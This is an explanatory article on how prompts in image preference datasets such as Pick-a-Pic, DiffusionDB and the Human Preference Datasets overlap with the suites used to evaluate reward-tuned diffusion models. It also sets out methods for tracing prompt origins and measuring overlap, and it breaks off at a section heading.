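# Overlap between image preference datasets and the prompts used to evaluate reward-tuned diffusion models

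## How reward-tuned image generators are trained and tested

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images. This training enables them to depict a wide range of things, but it provides little information about which of two acceptable pictures a person would prefer. Reward tuning, a later and much shorter stage, supplies some of that information. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices between images, then adjusts the generator until the reward model gives its images higher scores.

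To show that the tuning worked, the developer compares the tuned and untuned generators on a list of prompts. This test is the last of four stages that use prompts, after training the reward model, tuning the generator, and choosing which saved version to report. Developers do not have to use a separate list for each stage, and the lists often come from the same few communities of users.

### From a person's choice to a reward model

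*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced a web application of the same name that collects image preferences. A user types a prompt, such as "a lighthouse made of stained glass, stormy sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k", and the application shows two images. The user picks one or marks a tie, a new image replaces the rejected one, and the round repeats until the user changes the prompt. The application records the prompt, the two images and the choice from each round, and a collection of these records is a preference dataset. The version used in the paper's experiments held 583,747 training comparisons, on 37,523 prompts by 4,375 people.

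*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took its data on people's choices from the chat history of a Discord server for users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Users there send a prompt to a bot, which returns several images, and then send one back for refinement. The paper counts the image sent back as the user's choice, which gave it 25,205 choices from 2,659 users. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead used hired annotators, who ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection from the same Discord server, so the annotators were judging images made from other people's prompts.

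PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on their records, encodes the prompt *x* and an image *y* as vectors and returns their scaled inner product, the score *s(x, y)*. For a pair of images, training minimises

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{e^{s(x,y_i)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}}$$

The values *p* represent the user's choice: (1, 0) for the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The values *p̂* are the probabilities implied by the scores. If the first lighthouse scores one point above the second, the implied probability that a person prefers it is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the user chose it, 1.31 if the user chose the other, and 0.12 if the user marked a tie. Training reduces these losses by widening the score gap in the first case, pushing towards reversing it in the second and closing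 it in the third. Without ties, the formula reduces to the loss that Xu and colleagues used, the negative logarithm of a sigmoid of the score difference. Much of the literature calls this a Bradley–Terry model.

Only differences between images for the same prompt enter the loss. The reward model is therefore trained directly only on the prompts in its dataset and has to extrapolate to all others. A prompt with hundreds of comparisons could also dominate training. To limit overfitting to a small set of prompts, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency.

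### From the reward model to a tuned generator

Tuning works without human raters. The generator produces images for a list of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Xu and colleagues did this by passing the gradient of the score back through one late denoising step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates a group of images for each prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and raises the probability of the images that score above it. Another family of methods, direct preference optimisation, trains the generator on the preference pairs without a reward model, so the prompts in the preference dataset are also the tuning prompts.

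*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning the generator FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 prompts from Arena, a website where users vote between the outputs of unnamed models. Each of 150 rounds drew 48 prompts and generated 24 images for each. That makes 7,200 draws, less than one per prompt on average. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from memorizing individual prompts, and more likely to come from a general shift in how the generator handles prompts of that type.

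Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, offer some evidence that the effect of reward tuning depends on the reward model's training data. They tuned FLUX.1-dev towards particular styles by adding style words to the prompts that the reward model scored. Words that were common in the reward model's training prompts, especially "painting", worked well. "Cyberpunk", which was rarer, produced grid-like artefacts and little improvement in human ratings. An evaluation suite that shares the preference dataset's vocabulary will tend to test a tuned generator where its reward signal was most reliable.

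### Choosing a checkpoint and running the final test

During tuning, the developer saves versions of the generator, called checkpoints, at intervals. The last checkpoint is often not the best, because a generator can keep raising its score by exploiting errors in the reward model while its images get worse. Ban and colleagues saw this when they tuned on a preference reward alone. In their main experiments, they compared five checkpoints from each run with the untuned model on 1,000 Arena prompts and reported the best checkpoint. *Precise* (2026), a study of sampling methods for reward tuning, instead reports the final checkpoint, except for one unstable baseline.

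Developers run the final test on an evaluation suite, a fixed list of prompts for comparing models. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a typical selection: the 500 test prompts of Pick-a-Pic; 500 of the 1,632 PartiPrompts, which were designed to test a broad range of abilities; and 125 prompts from each of four styles in the HPSv2 dataset. Some studies score the images with reward models, but human comparison is a stronger test. People see one image from the tuned model and one from the baseline for the same prompt, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. The human win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tuned model wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win. A rate of 50% means no overall preference.

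Xu and colleagues found that their reward-tuned model had a human win rate over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 of 58.79% on 466 DiffusionDB prompts and 58.49% on 90 prompts from a designed benchmark. The similar result on prompts from outside DiffusionDB is mildly reassuring, although 90 prompts are too few to rule out a difference of several points between the two sets.

A win rate measures how often people prefer an image, not how strongly. It also differs from other figures reported as human evaluation. Annotators working for Shen and colleagues rated images on a four-level scale, and the share with an overall rating of "excellent" rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. Converting that result into a win rate would require the underlying ratings. Arena publishes Elo scores computed from votes against many models. The 69-point lead that Ban and colleagues report over untuned FLUX.2-dev would correspond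 to winning about 60% of direct comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Their paper also gives a win rate of 0.660, but an AI model judged those comparisons.

Three of these studies show how differently the four entry points can be filled.

| Where prompts enter | Xu and colleagues | *Precise* | Ban and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | DiffusionDB | Pick-a-Pic, for PickScore (one of three rewards) | Arena, about 5 million votes |
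| Generator tuning | DiffusionDB | Pick-a-Pic training captions | 10,000 Arena prompts |
| Checkpoint selection | One epoch of training for every method | Final checkpoint | Best of five on 1,000 Arena prompts |
| Final test | 466 DiffusionDB and 90 designed prompts, human judges | 2,048 other Pick-a-Pic training captions, scored by reward models | The same 1,000 prompts, AI judge; then live votes by Arena users |

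The middle column can be misleading. The 2,048 test captions in *Precise* are new to the generator, since the tuning list excludes them, but they may not be new to PickScore, because they come from the training portion of the dataset behind it. The term "held out" is therefore clear only when it specifies which of the four uses the captions were held out from.

### Three kinds of overlap

Training and test prompts can coincide to different degrees. The stained-glass lighthouse shows the range.

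| | Prompt |
|---|---|
| In the training list | a lighthouse made of stained glass, stormy sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k |
| Literal overlap | A lighthouse made of stained glass, stormy sea, golden hour, highly detailed, 8K. |
| Near-duplicate overlap | stained-glass lighthouse in a storm at sunset, intricate details, 8k |
| Same-source overlap | a clockwork owl asleep on a library desk, golden hour, highly detailed, 8k |

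Literal overlap means that the same prompt appears in both the training and test lists, ignoring trivial differences such as capitals and punctuation. Near-duplicate overlap means that the test prompt is an edited or paraphrased version of a training prompt. Same-source overlap means that the prompts differ in content but come from the same community in the same setting. For example, a prompt for an owl and a prompt for a lighthouse can both end in "golden hour, highly detailed, 8k", stock phrases among people who write prompts as a hobby.

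All three kinds of overlap arise easily from ordinary user behaviour. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied seven months of prompts from CivitAI, a site for sharing image models. Exact repeats made up 40–50% of submissions, and removing them cut 5.9 million prompts to 2.7 million. A developer who randomly split the submissions in such a log would put many identical prompts in both the training and test sets. The wording of the distinct prompts also converged over time on popular community tags, which can produce same-source overlap.

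Developers take precautions, mostly against the closer forms of overlap. Kirstain and colleagues drew their validation and test prompts from 1,000 different users and kept every comparison on those exact prompts out of the training set. This rule doesn't exclude edited versions of test prompts, and Pick-a-Pic users could edit their prompts whenever they liked. For one task, in which scripts generate the prompts from templates, Liu and colleagues also treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt and removed such variants from training. This works for templates, but free text allows far more ways to say the same thing.

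Reusing a test list for selection is a separate problem, and it can inflate a result even when the training and test prompts don't overlap. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 new prompts, compares five checkpoints on them and reports the winner's score on the same 1,000. Even if the five are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead and inflate its reported score. Searching the training data for matching prompts won't reveal this problem, because there are no matches to find. Avoiding it requires another list that played no part in any choice. Kirstain and colleagues chose among checkpoints of PickScore on 500 validation prompts and measured its accuracy on 500 others. *MEND* (2026), which presents another tuning method, tests on the 200-prompt DrawBench suite and repeats its main comparison on DrawBench prompts "held out from all design decisions".

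### Which prompts the claim is about

Whether overlap is a fault depends on the claim being made. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveys leakage errors in 17 scientific fields. It counts dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. For image generators, the relevant population is the set of prompts that the claimed gain is about. Inflation is the reported gain minus the gain the same model would show on new prompts from that population, so it has no definite value unless the population is specified.

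A developer who claims that Discord users will prefer the tuned model can fairly test it on new Discord prompts, because these resemble the training prompts in vocabulary and taste, as future Discord prompts will. The same test only weakly supports a claim about people in general. Testing on exact copies of training prompts is harder to justify, though it does no harm if the claim is about traffic in which prompts repeat at the same rate. Using the test prompts to select a model is a fault under either claim.

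Papers seldom state which population a prompt suite represents, and researchers disagree about which one it should. Kirstain and colleagues recommend Pick-a-Pic prompts over the captions of MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, arguing that users mostly want pictures no camera could take. They contrast the Pick-a-Pic prompt "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city" with the MS-COCO caption "The pantry door of the small kitchen is closed." But their users came through social media and were interested in generating images. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) cautions that Pick-a-Pic prompts carry those users' biases, such as a preference for artistic content. Kirstain and colleagues similarly suggest that the reward model of Wu and colleagues may fit the narrower population of one Discord server.

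In the Arena study, the live vote is a good test of a claim about Arena users because the judges are people from that population. The 1,000-prompt list is narrower, since Ban and colleagues had filtered out non-English prompts, very short ones and those that hinge on obscure names. They also ran the tuned model on 791 prompts from an outside benchmark that they had not used for training or selection. The win rate, again with an AI judge, fell from 0.660 to 0.601. They suggest that the outside prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement. Luck in the choice of checkpoint or a closer fit to Arena's style of prompt would also produce such a drop, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from the two win rates alone. Neither list is a sample of what people in general would ask for.

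## Tracing where the prompts came from

A reader has to know who wrote the prompts in each list before judging whether a test suits a claim. Dataset names give little help, because lists with different names can share a source. For example, three quarters of the benchmark that accompanies HPS v2, a widely used reward model, consists of reworded messages from the Discord server that also supplied ImageReward's prompts. Tracing a list usually means reading two or three dataset papers in turn, until one describes how people wrote the prompts. The prompts in commonly used datasets originally come from the official Discord server for Stable Diffusion, the Pick-a-Pic web application, the captions of COCO photographs or, more recently, the users of the commercial generator Midjourney.

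### Three datasets from one Discord server

Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) built DiffusionDB by downloading chat messages from the official Stable Diffusion server. They focused on channels where users type a prompt and some settings, and a bot replies with images. A script then matched each image to its prompt. The dataset contains 14 million images and 1,819,808 unique prompts, or nearly eight images per prompt. The team chose this server because Stable Diffusion was the only open-source large text-to-image model at the time, and because the server's rules banned illegal, hateful and sexual images. The prompts therefore all come from people who joined a chat server to try the first version of one model.

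A language detector classed 98.3% of these users' unique prompts as English. Wang and colleagues found that common phrases included "highly detailed", "intricate" and "greg rutkowski", the name of a fantasy illustrator. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) later counted Rutkowski's name in about 15% of the prompts and "artstation", a portfolio site for artists, in 28.5%. Users added such terms because the words seemed to produce more detailed pictures.

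DiffusionDB also stores a hashed username and a timestamp with every image. An evaluator who samples prompts from it can use these fields to keep each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set, but not both, or to test only on prompts newer than the training prompts.

The image choices by Discord users that Wu and colleagues collected for their first reward model are now called Human Preference Dataset v1 (HPD v1). Its 25,205 prompts come from the "dreambot" channel of the Stable Foundation server, which they also identify as the source of DiffusionDB. Both teams used the same program to export the chat history. Some messages could therefore be in both collections, although HPD v1 includes only sessions in which a user sent an image back for refinement.

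The HPD v1 study is an early case in which the same community supplied data for every stage. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model on 20,205 of the "dreambot" prompts. They used it to select 37,572 preferred and 21,108 non-preferred images from DiffusionDB, then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these and a larger set of ordinary web images. Five participants compared the tuned and original models on 100 random DiffusionDB prompts, and the tuned model won a majority of the votes on 72% of them. This is reasonable evidence about what the server's users would get from the tuned model, but weaker evidence about people outside that group, such as someone who asks for "a birthday card for my aunt". The team lists as a limitation that experienced users wrote many of the prompts and probably adapted their wording to Stable Diffusion in ways that depart from normal language.

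Xu and colleagues took the prompts for ImageReward directly from DiffusionDB. They used an algorithm that compared prompts by meaning to select 10,000 varied ones, and annotators produced valid rankings for 8,878 of them. Selecting for variety should reduce near-copies within the list, but it doesn't change who wrote the prompts or prevent copies of them from appearing in other samples from DiffusionDB.

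Xu and colleagues set aside 466 of the ranked prompts to test the reward model, choosing those whose annotators agreed most with the researchers. They also used 466 DiffusionDB prompts when they had people evaluate the tuned generator, which suggests they reused the same list. If so, the test prompts were new to the reward model. But they came from the same server as the reward model's training prompts and the tuning prompts, which the team also sampled from DiffusionDB.

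### Rewritten prompts in HPD v2 and HPD v3

The second Human Preference Dataset, HPD v2, is the training data for HPS v2 and contains 798,090 choices by hired annotators. Its makers worried that the stock phrases in DiffusionDB would confuse annotators and disadvantage generators that had not learned terms like "artstation". They therefore had ChatGPT remove references to resolution, lighting, artists and websites, and restate each prompt in one sentence. One original prompt was for "queen goddess isis" in the style of two named painters, and specified both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. ChatGPT rewrote this as "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis."

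Because of this rewriting, a search for exact matches between HPD v2 and ImageReward will find very little, even where two prompts come from the same Discord message. The full Isis prompt could be in one dataset's training list while its one-sentence version is in the other's test list. HPD v2's training list takes 79,343 prompts from DiffusionDB, about 4.4% of the unique prompts there. If HPD v2 and ImageReward had both sampled at random, about 390 of ImageReward's 8,878 prompts would also appear in HPD v2 in rewritten form. But one team selected for variety and the other filtered out offensive text, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

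A reward model that learns from tens of thousands of sentences written by ChatGPT may also work best on prompts in that style, and HPD v2's test prompts share it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have introduced a bias, though they didn't notice one. The prompts' subjects are still those that interested the Discord users. Wu and colleagues point out that logos and graphic design, for example, get little attention.

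All three HPD v2 lists follow the same recipe.

| HPD v2 list | Rewritten DiffusionDB prompts | COCO captions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 79,343 | 28,172 | 107,515 |
| Testing the reward model | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Benchmark for generators | 2,400 | 800 | 3,200 |

The benchmark has 3,200 prompts, 800 in each of four styles: animation, concept art, painting and photo. The photo prompts are the COCO captions. Each list is about one quarter captions and three quarters rewritten Discord messages, so developers who tune a generator with HPS v2 and then test it on the benchmark use the same mixture twice. The benchmark is easy to confuse with the 400-prompt list, which Wu and colleagues made to measure how well reward models predict human choices and also used to set HPS v2's training parameters. They made the benchmark to compare generators, but some later studies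 use the 400-prompt list for that.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended HPD v2 into HPD v3. They kept 103,700 of the HPD v2 prompts and generated new images for them with more recent models. They also gathered 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet, had vision-language models caption them, and used the captions as prompts. Finally, they collected 331,955 images from Midjourney's Discord channels, along with the users' prompts and choices.

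HPD v3 is broader than HPD v2 but keeps most of its prompts, so anyone who trains on HPD v3 and tests on an HPD v2 list needs to check which of the older prompts HPD v3 retains. No user wrote the photo captions in HPD v3, but Ma and colleagues chose the photographs to match the mix of subjects in JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney prompts, so the captions still reflect what Midjourney users ask for.

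The HPD v3 benchmark is even closer to its reward model's training data. Ma and colleagues sampled its 12,000 prompts from HPD v3, 1,000 for each of 12 subject categories, and scored the results with HPSv3, the reward model they had trained on HPD v3. They report training HPSv3 on 1.5 million comparisons, but HPD v3 contains 1.17 million, so HPSv3 presumably learned from other data as well. An evaluator should therefore not treat HPD v3 as a complete list of the reward model's training data.

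### Pick-a-Pic's separate origin

Many datasets descend from DiffusionDB, but Pick-a-Pic collected its own prompts. Kirstain and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, who logged in to the Pick-a-Pic application with a Gmail or Discord account and typed their own prompts. Testing a generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic with DiffusionDB prompts therefore uses text from a different platform.

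Even so, the two groups of users were probably similar. Both were experimenting with image generators in their spare time soon after Stable Diffusion appeared, and some people may have used both services. Two of the Pick-a-Pic paper's six authors worked at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, so some shared recruitment is plausible but unproven.

Testing reward models on Pick-a-Pic choices gives better evidence. Kirstain and colleagues found that the reward model trained on HPD v1 predicted 66.7% of the choices in their test set, with half credit for some ties. Friends and colleagues of the team, who had not written the prompts, predicted 68.0%, and PickScore predicted 70.5%. ImageReward predicted only 61.1%, not far above the 56.8% expected from random guessing. The HPD v1 model and ImageReward were both trained on prompts from the same Discord server, but the people who wrote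 the prompts made the choices in HPD v1, while hired annotators made those in ImageReward's data. The result suggests that Discord users and Pick-a-Pic users had similar tastes, but it isn't conclusive because the two reward models also have different architectures.

The closest overlap for Pick-a-Pic is between its own training and test sets. Kirstain and colleagues kept exact copies of the test prompts out of the training set, but they split the data by prompt, not by user, so other prompts by the same users could stay in the training set. Some of a model's score on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts therefore comes from prompts by people whose other prompts and choices it has already learned from.

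PickScore was trained on an early, smaller version of Pick-a-Pic, but recent tuning studies use Pick-a-Pic v2, which has 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts according to *FestDPO*. A developer who tunes on v2 and then scores the images with PickScore has to check the test prompts against both training sets, because a prompt held out from one may appear in the other.

### Suites that don't come from user logs

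PartiPrompts and DrawBench are the usual alternatives to user prompts. PartiPrompts has 1,632 English prompts, each labeled with its subject and the feature that makes it difficult to draw. *FestDPO* took an equal number from each subject category, so its average gives small categories more weight than an average over the full list would. DrawBench, from the developers of Google's Imagen generator, has 200 prompts in 11 categories.

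Both suites appeared in the first half of 2022, before the public release of Stable Diffusion, so neither can contain prompts copied from DiffusionDB or Pick-a-Pic. Copying in the other direction is quite possible, because the lists are public and an enthusiast who wants to test a new generator on a well-known prompt can paste it into Discord or Pick-a-Pic. The preference datasets may therefore contain prompts from either suite, so it is still worth searching for matches. DrawBench's independence is also a little less clear than that of PartiPrompts, because Wu and colleagues describe it, alongside DiffusionDB, as a source of user-written prompts.

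A more practical weakness of DrawBench is that it has only 200 prompts. The HPD v2 team split each suite into groups of prompts and checked how much a generator's average HPS v2 score varied between groups. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the standard deviation was 0.57 on DrawBench and between 0.08 and 0.23 on the four styles of their own benchmark. Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 raised the DrawBench average by only 0.08. Averages over smaller groups vary more, and 200 prompts can't be split into large groups. DrawBench can reveal a big change in a generator, but noise could easily hide a modest gain from reward tuning.

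The 90 designed prompts in the ImageReward study came from MT Bench, a multi-task benchmark for image generators that is unrelated to the chatbot test of the same name. Xu and colleagues used these prompts to test their own method and three earlier ones. Human win rates over the untuned model were not consistently higher for prompts from DiffusionDB.

| Tuning method | Win rate on 466 DiffusionDB prompts | Win rate on 90 MT Bench prompts |
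|---|---|---|
| Dataset filtering, from the HPD v1 study | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% | 43.3% |

Two of the methods did better on the user prompts and one on the designed prompts. Xu and colleagues say RAFT and reward-weighted training did poorly partly because their inventors hadn't tuned on real users' prompts. Both methods lost to the untuned model on the designed prompts too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

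COCO captions differ from all of these because their writers were describing existing pictures, usually amateur photographs of people or objects in everyday settings, rather than requesting new ones. This makes COCO independent of every user community, but not of every reward model. More than a quarter of HPD v2's training prompts are COCO captions, and HPD v3 inherits captions from HPD v2. COCO is therefore a poor outside test for a generator tuned with HPS v2. Xu and colleagues also raise the concern that COCO may have leaked into the original training data of some generators. This matters most when comparing generators from different developers, because a tuned model and its untuned baseline have the same original training data, so any leak should help both.

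### What recent studies train and test on

*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Pick-a-Pic v2 as the standard dataset in earlier work on tuning from preference pairs. It remains popular. *FestDPO* trains on it, and *Precise* trains on its captions without the preference labels. The Arena study by Ban and colleagues is an exception, because its training, selection and main test prompts all come from Arena's own users.

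*FestDPO* includes a human study on 80 prompts from its three suites. Its tuned version of the generator SDXL-Turbo received a mean aesthetic rating of 3.86, against 3.15 for the untuned model. Each mean covers all 80 prompts, so it combines ratings on Pick-a-Pic's own test split with ratings on the designed PartiPrompts. Separate means for each suite would show whether people saw as much improvement on prompts with no connection to the training data, although the comparison would be rough with so few prompts.

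Li and colleagues tuned two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic v2. They tuned the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on a subset of HPD v3 that included only comparisons between images from certain generators. They tested every model on all 1,632 PartiPrompts, the 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts and the 400 HPD v2 test prompts.

The test suite closest to the training data is the Pick-a-Pic test for the older generators and the HPD v2 test for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The HPD v2 overlap becomes clear only after tracing the training subset to HPD v3, then to HPD v2, DiffusionDB and the Discord server. The filter is unlikely to have removed the HPD v2 prompts, because it keeps images from FLUX.1-dev, which Ma and colleagues had used to make new images for those prompts. The same suite can therefore be fairly distant from one model's training data but close to another's,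 even within the same paper.

Li and colleagues publish scores for each suite, which allow a first check on whether this matters. The table gives each tuned model's gain over its untuned version, as measured by two reward models. Both generators were trained on Pick-a-Pic v2.

| Generator and scorer | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.0102 | 0.0110 | 0.0058 |
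| SDXL, PickScore | 0.0054 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv3 | 1.54 | 5.71 | 1.91 |
| SDXL, HPSv3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Gains in PickScore are smallest on PartiPrompts, as expected if the improvement is partly specific to user prompts. Gains in HPSv3 don't fit that explanation, because they are smallest on Pick-a-Pic's own test split and largest on the HPD v2 test, whose prompts resemble HPSv3's training data. The origin of the scorer's data may therefore matter as much as the origin of the tuning data. The suites also differ in difficulty and in how much room for improvement the untuned model leaves, so these figures can't isolate the effect of prompt source.

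Prompt overlap is less of a problem for comparisons between tuning methods. Two of the rival methods in the *Linear-DPO* study, Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO, were also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so they should also benefit from any familiar prompts. Overlap could still inflate the gain over the untuned model, because only the tuned model was trained on the preference data.

### Training sources against evaluation suites

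The table below combines these origins, using four labels:

- "Same list, split" means that the training and test prompts are parts of one dataset, or that the training dataset has absorbed the one the test came from.
- "Same source" means that separate datasets drew on the same server or caption collection.
- "Related community" means that similar people wrote the prompts on different platforms.
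- "Independent" means that the test prompts have no known link to the training prompts.

The HPS v2 benchmark and the HPD v2 test share a column because they have the same mixture of sources. The label in that column describes the rewritten Discord prompts, except in the rows for HPD v2 and HPD v3, where it also covers the captions. For a model trained on Pick-a-Pic, the quarter of those lists that comes from COCO is independent of the training data. The last four rows cover recent tuning studies, and a dash means that the study's main test didn't use the suite.

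| Training source | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 benchmark, HPD v2 test | PartiPrompts | DrawBench | MT Bench | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | Related community | Same source | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| HPD v1 | Related community | Same source | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| ImageReward | Related community | Same source | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
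| HPD v2 | Related community | Same list, split | Independent | Independent | Independent | Same source |
| HPD v3 | Related community | Same list, split | Independent | Independent | Independent | Same source |
| Pick-a-Pic | Same list, split | Related community | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent |
| *FestDPO*: Pick-a-Pic v2 | Same list, split | Related community | Independent | – | – | – |
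| Li and colleagues, older generators: Pick-a-Pic v2 | Same list, split | Related community | Independent | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium: HPD v3 subset | Related community | Same list, split | Independent | – | – | – |
| *Precise*: Pick-a-Pic training captions | Same list, split (2,048 other training captions) | – | – | – | – | – |

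## Measuring the overlap between two prompt lists

An evaluator has to compare the texts of two prompt lists to find out how many prompts they share, because the lists' history shows only whether they could share any. The evaluator needs to compare the test list separately with each list the developer used earlier, since a prompt can be new to the generator but not to the reward model. Strict matching is a sensible first step because it gives few false matches, but it misses many shared prompts. Looser methods can then find more of them, though a person has to check the results.

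### Confirming which lists the study used

The evaluator should first check that they have the right files, because papers use the same or similar names for different lists. *InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the 3,200 prompts of the HPS v2 benchmark the HPDv2 test set, while Li and colleagues use nearly the same name for the 400-prompt list.

If a paper gives only the name of a prompt list, readers can sometimes infer the list's size from the results. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, give "HPSV2" as one of their three sources of test prompts. Of the 40 win rates they report on it, 39 are multiples of 0.05%, which fits 2,000 comparisons each. Their win rates on the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts are all multiples of 0.04%, which fits 2,500 comparisons, or five images per prompt. At five images per prompt, 2,000 comparisons would mean 400 prompts,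 so they almost certainly used the shorter HPD v2 list.

Papers also differ on the test split of Pick-a-Pic v2. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, use a test split of 500 unique prompts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, write that the dataset has no predefined splits, so they made their own and kept 500 prompts for testing. Two papers can therefore both report results on 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts but use different prompts.

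This did not affect the generators in the *POET* study, because Chen and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite prompts and left the generators unchanged. But if another team used those 500 prompts to test a generator tuned on the usual training split, most of the test prompts would probably also be training prompts, because that split contains nearly all of the dataset's prompts.

Developers who split the data themselves can also create overlap by splitting the comparisons instead of the prompts. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 14 comparisons per prompt, so if a developer sets aside 500 comparisons at random, the training data will still contain other comparisons for nearly all of the same prompts.

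The list of prompts used for tuning may be much smaller than the dataset it came from. Wu, Ruan and colleagues ranked the images in the Pick-a-Pic v2 training split with an automatic scorer and by default tuned on only the top 500. Their generator therefore learned from at most 500 of the dataset's roughly 59,000 prompts. Comparing a test list with all 59,000 would greatly overstate how many test prompts appeared in the tuning data.

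The figures below help to identify a list when its name is unclear.

| List | Figures to look for |
|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 25,205 prompts and 98,807 images; 20,205 prompts for training |
| HPD v2, training | 107,515 prompts |
| HPD v2, test of reward models | 400 prompts |
| HPS v2 benchmark for generators | 3,200 prompts in four sets of 800 |
| Pick-a-Pic, version used for PickScore, training | 583,747 comparisons on 37,523 prompts |
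| Pick-a-Pic v2, training | 959,040 comparisons, or 851,293 without ties, on 58,960 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic, validation and test | 500 prompts each |

If a paper names HPS v2 prompts as its test set but gives the HPD v1 figures, either the description mixes up the two datasets or the test was not the one named. The evaluator then has to check the code or ask the authors.

### Cleaning the text and matching exactly

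Cleaning removes differences that don't change the request. The usual steps are to convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation and reduce repeated spaces to one. Hyphens need separate treatment because DiffusionDB prompts often have spaces around them, as in Wang and colleagues' example "a keeshond puppy, watercolor painting by jean - baptiste monge, muted colors". Someone typing the same request into Pick-a-Pic would more likely write "jean-baptiste". Replacing hyphens with spaces in both lists, instead of deleting them, makes the two versions match.

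Developers sometimes add their own words to prompts, and the evaluator has to remove them. In their first study, Wu and colleagues put "Weird image." in front of the caption of every non-preferred image to teach the generator to associate those words with bad pictures. An exact search of the tuning captions would miss all 21,108 of these unless the evaluator deleted the prefix first. Kirstain and colleagues also added praise such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning" to users' prompts in an experiment on picking the best of several images.

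Matching full prompts can also miss overlap between very long ones. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses only the first 75 tokens (words or parts of words) of a prompt. Wang and colleagues found a spike in prompt lengths at this limit, which suggests that many users wrote prompts that exceeded it. Two prompts that differ only after the first 75 tokens give this model the same input. Cutting the prompts in both lists to 75 tokens before matching will catch such pairs, but this makes sense only for generators with that limit.

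Once the text is clean, exact matching is a lookup. It finds the copy of the stained-glass lighthouse prompt that differs only in its capitals and final full stop. Nobody has to judge whether two matched prompts are the same, although prompts as short as "a cat" can match because two people typed them independently. Exact matching misses any prompt in which the user changed a word. If users often reorder their phrases, the evaluator can split each prompt at the commas, sort the pieces alphabetically and match again.

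### Counting repeated prompts

Repeated prompts within a list affect what an overlap figure means. Wu and colleagues report in the HPS v2 paper that 34.9% of the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic use prompts that occur more than 50 times, though these are only 4.7% of the unique prompts. In the version with 583,747 comparisons, that is about 1,760 prompts averaging 115 comparisons each, while the other prompts average about 11.

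Pick-a-Pic records a new comparison each time a user chooses between two images, so one person who spends an evening on a single prompt can produce dozens. The high counts therefore don't mean that many people typed the same words.

An evaluator should report both the number of matching test prompts and the number of training comparisons on those prompts. If ten test prompts match ten average prompts from the heavily repeated group, the training data contains over 1,100 comparisons on them, but only about 110 if the matches come from the rest of the prompts. A generator tuned on every comparison is therefore trained far more on the test prompts in the first case.

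Prompts that are repeated in a test list get extra weight. Wu, Ruan and colleagues counted the unique prompts in the HPS v2 benchmark and found that three of its four sets had fewer than the nominal 800.

| Set | Prompts | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | 800 | 781 |
| Concept art | 800 | 795 |
| Painting | 800 | 798 |
| Photo | 800 | 800 |

They kept the duplicates in their test so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. That seems reasonable, since the 26 surplus entries are less than 1% of the benchmark. The duplicates are all in the sets that ChatGPT rewrote, possibly because some of the original messages differed only in style words that ChatGPT removed. The photo set, which consists of COCO captions, has none. An evaluator should still remove duplicates before calculating an overlap percentage, or one matching prompt could count twice.

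### Matching by shared word sequences

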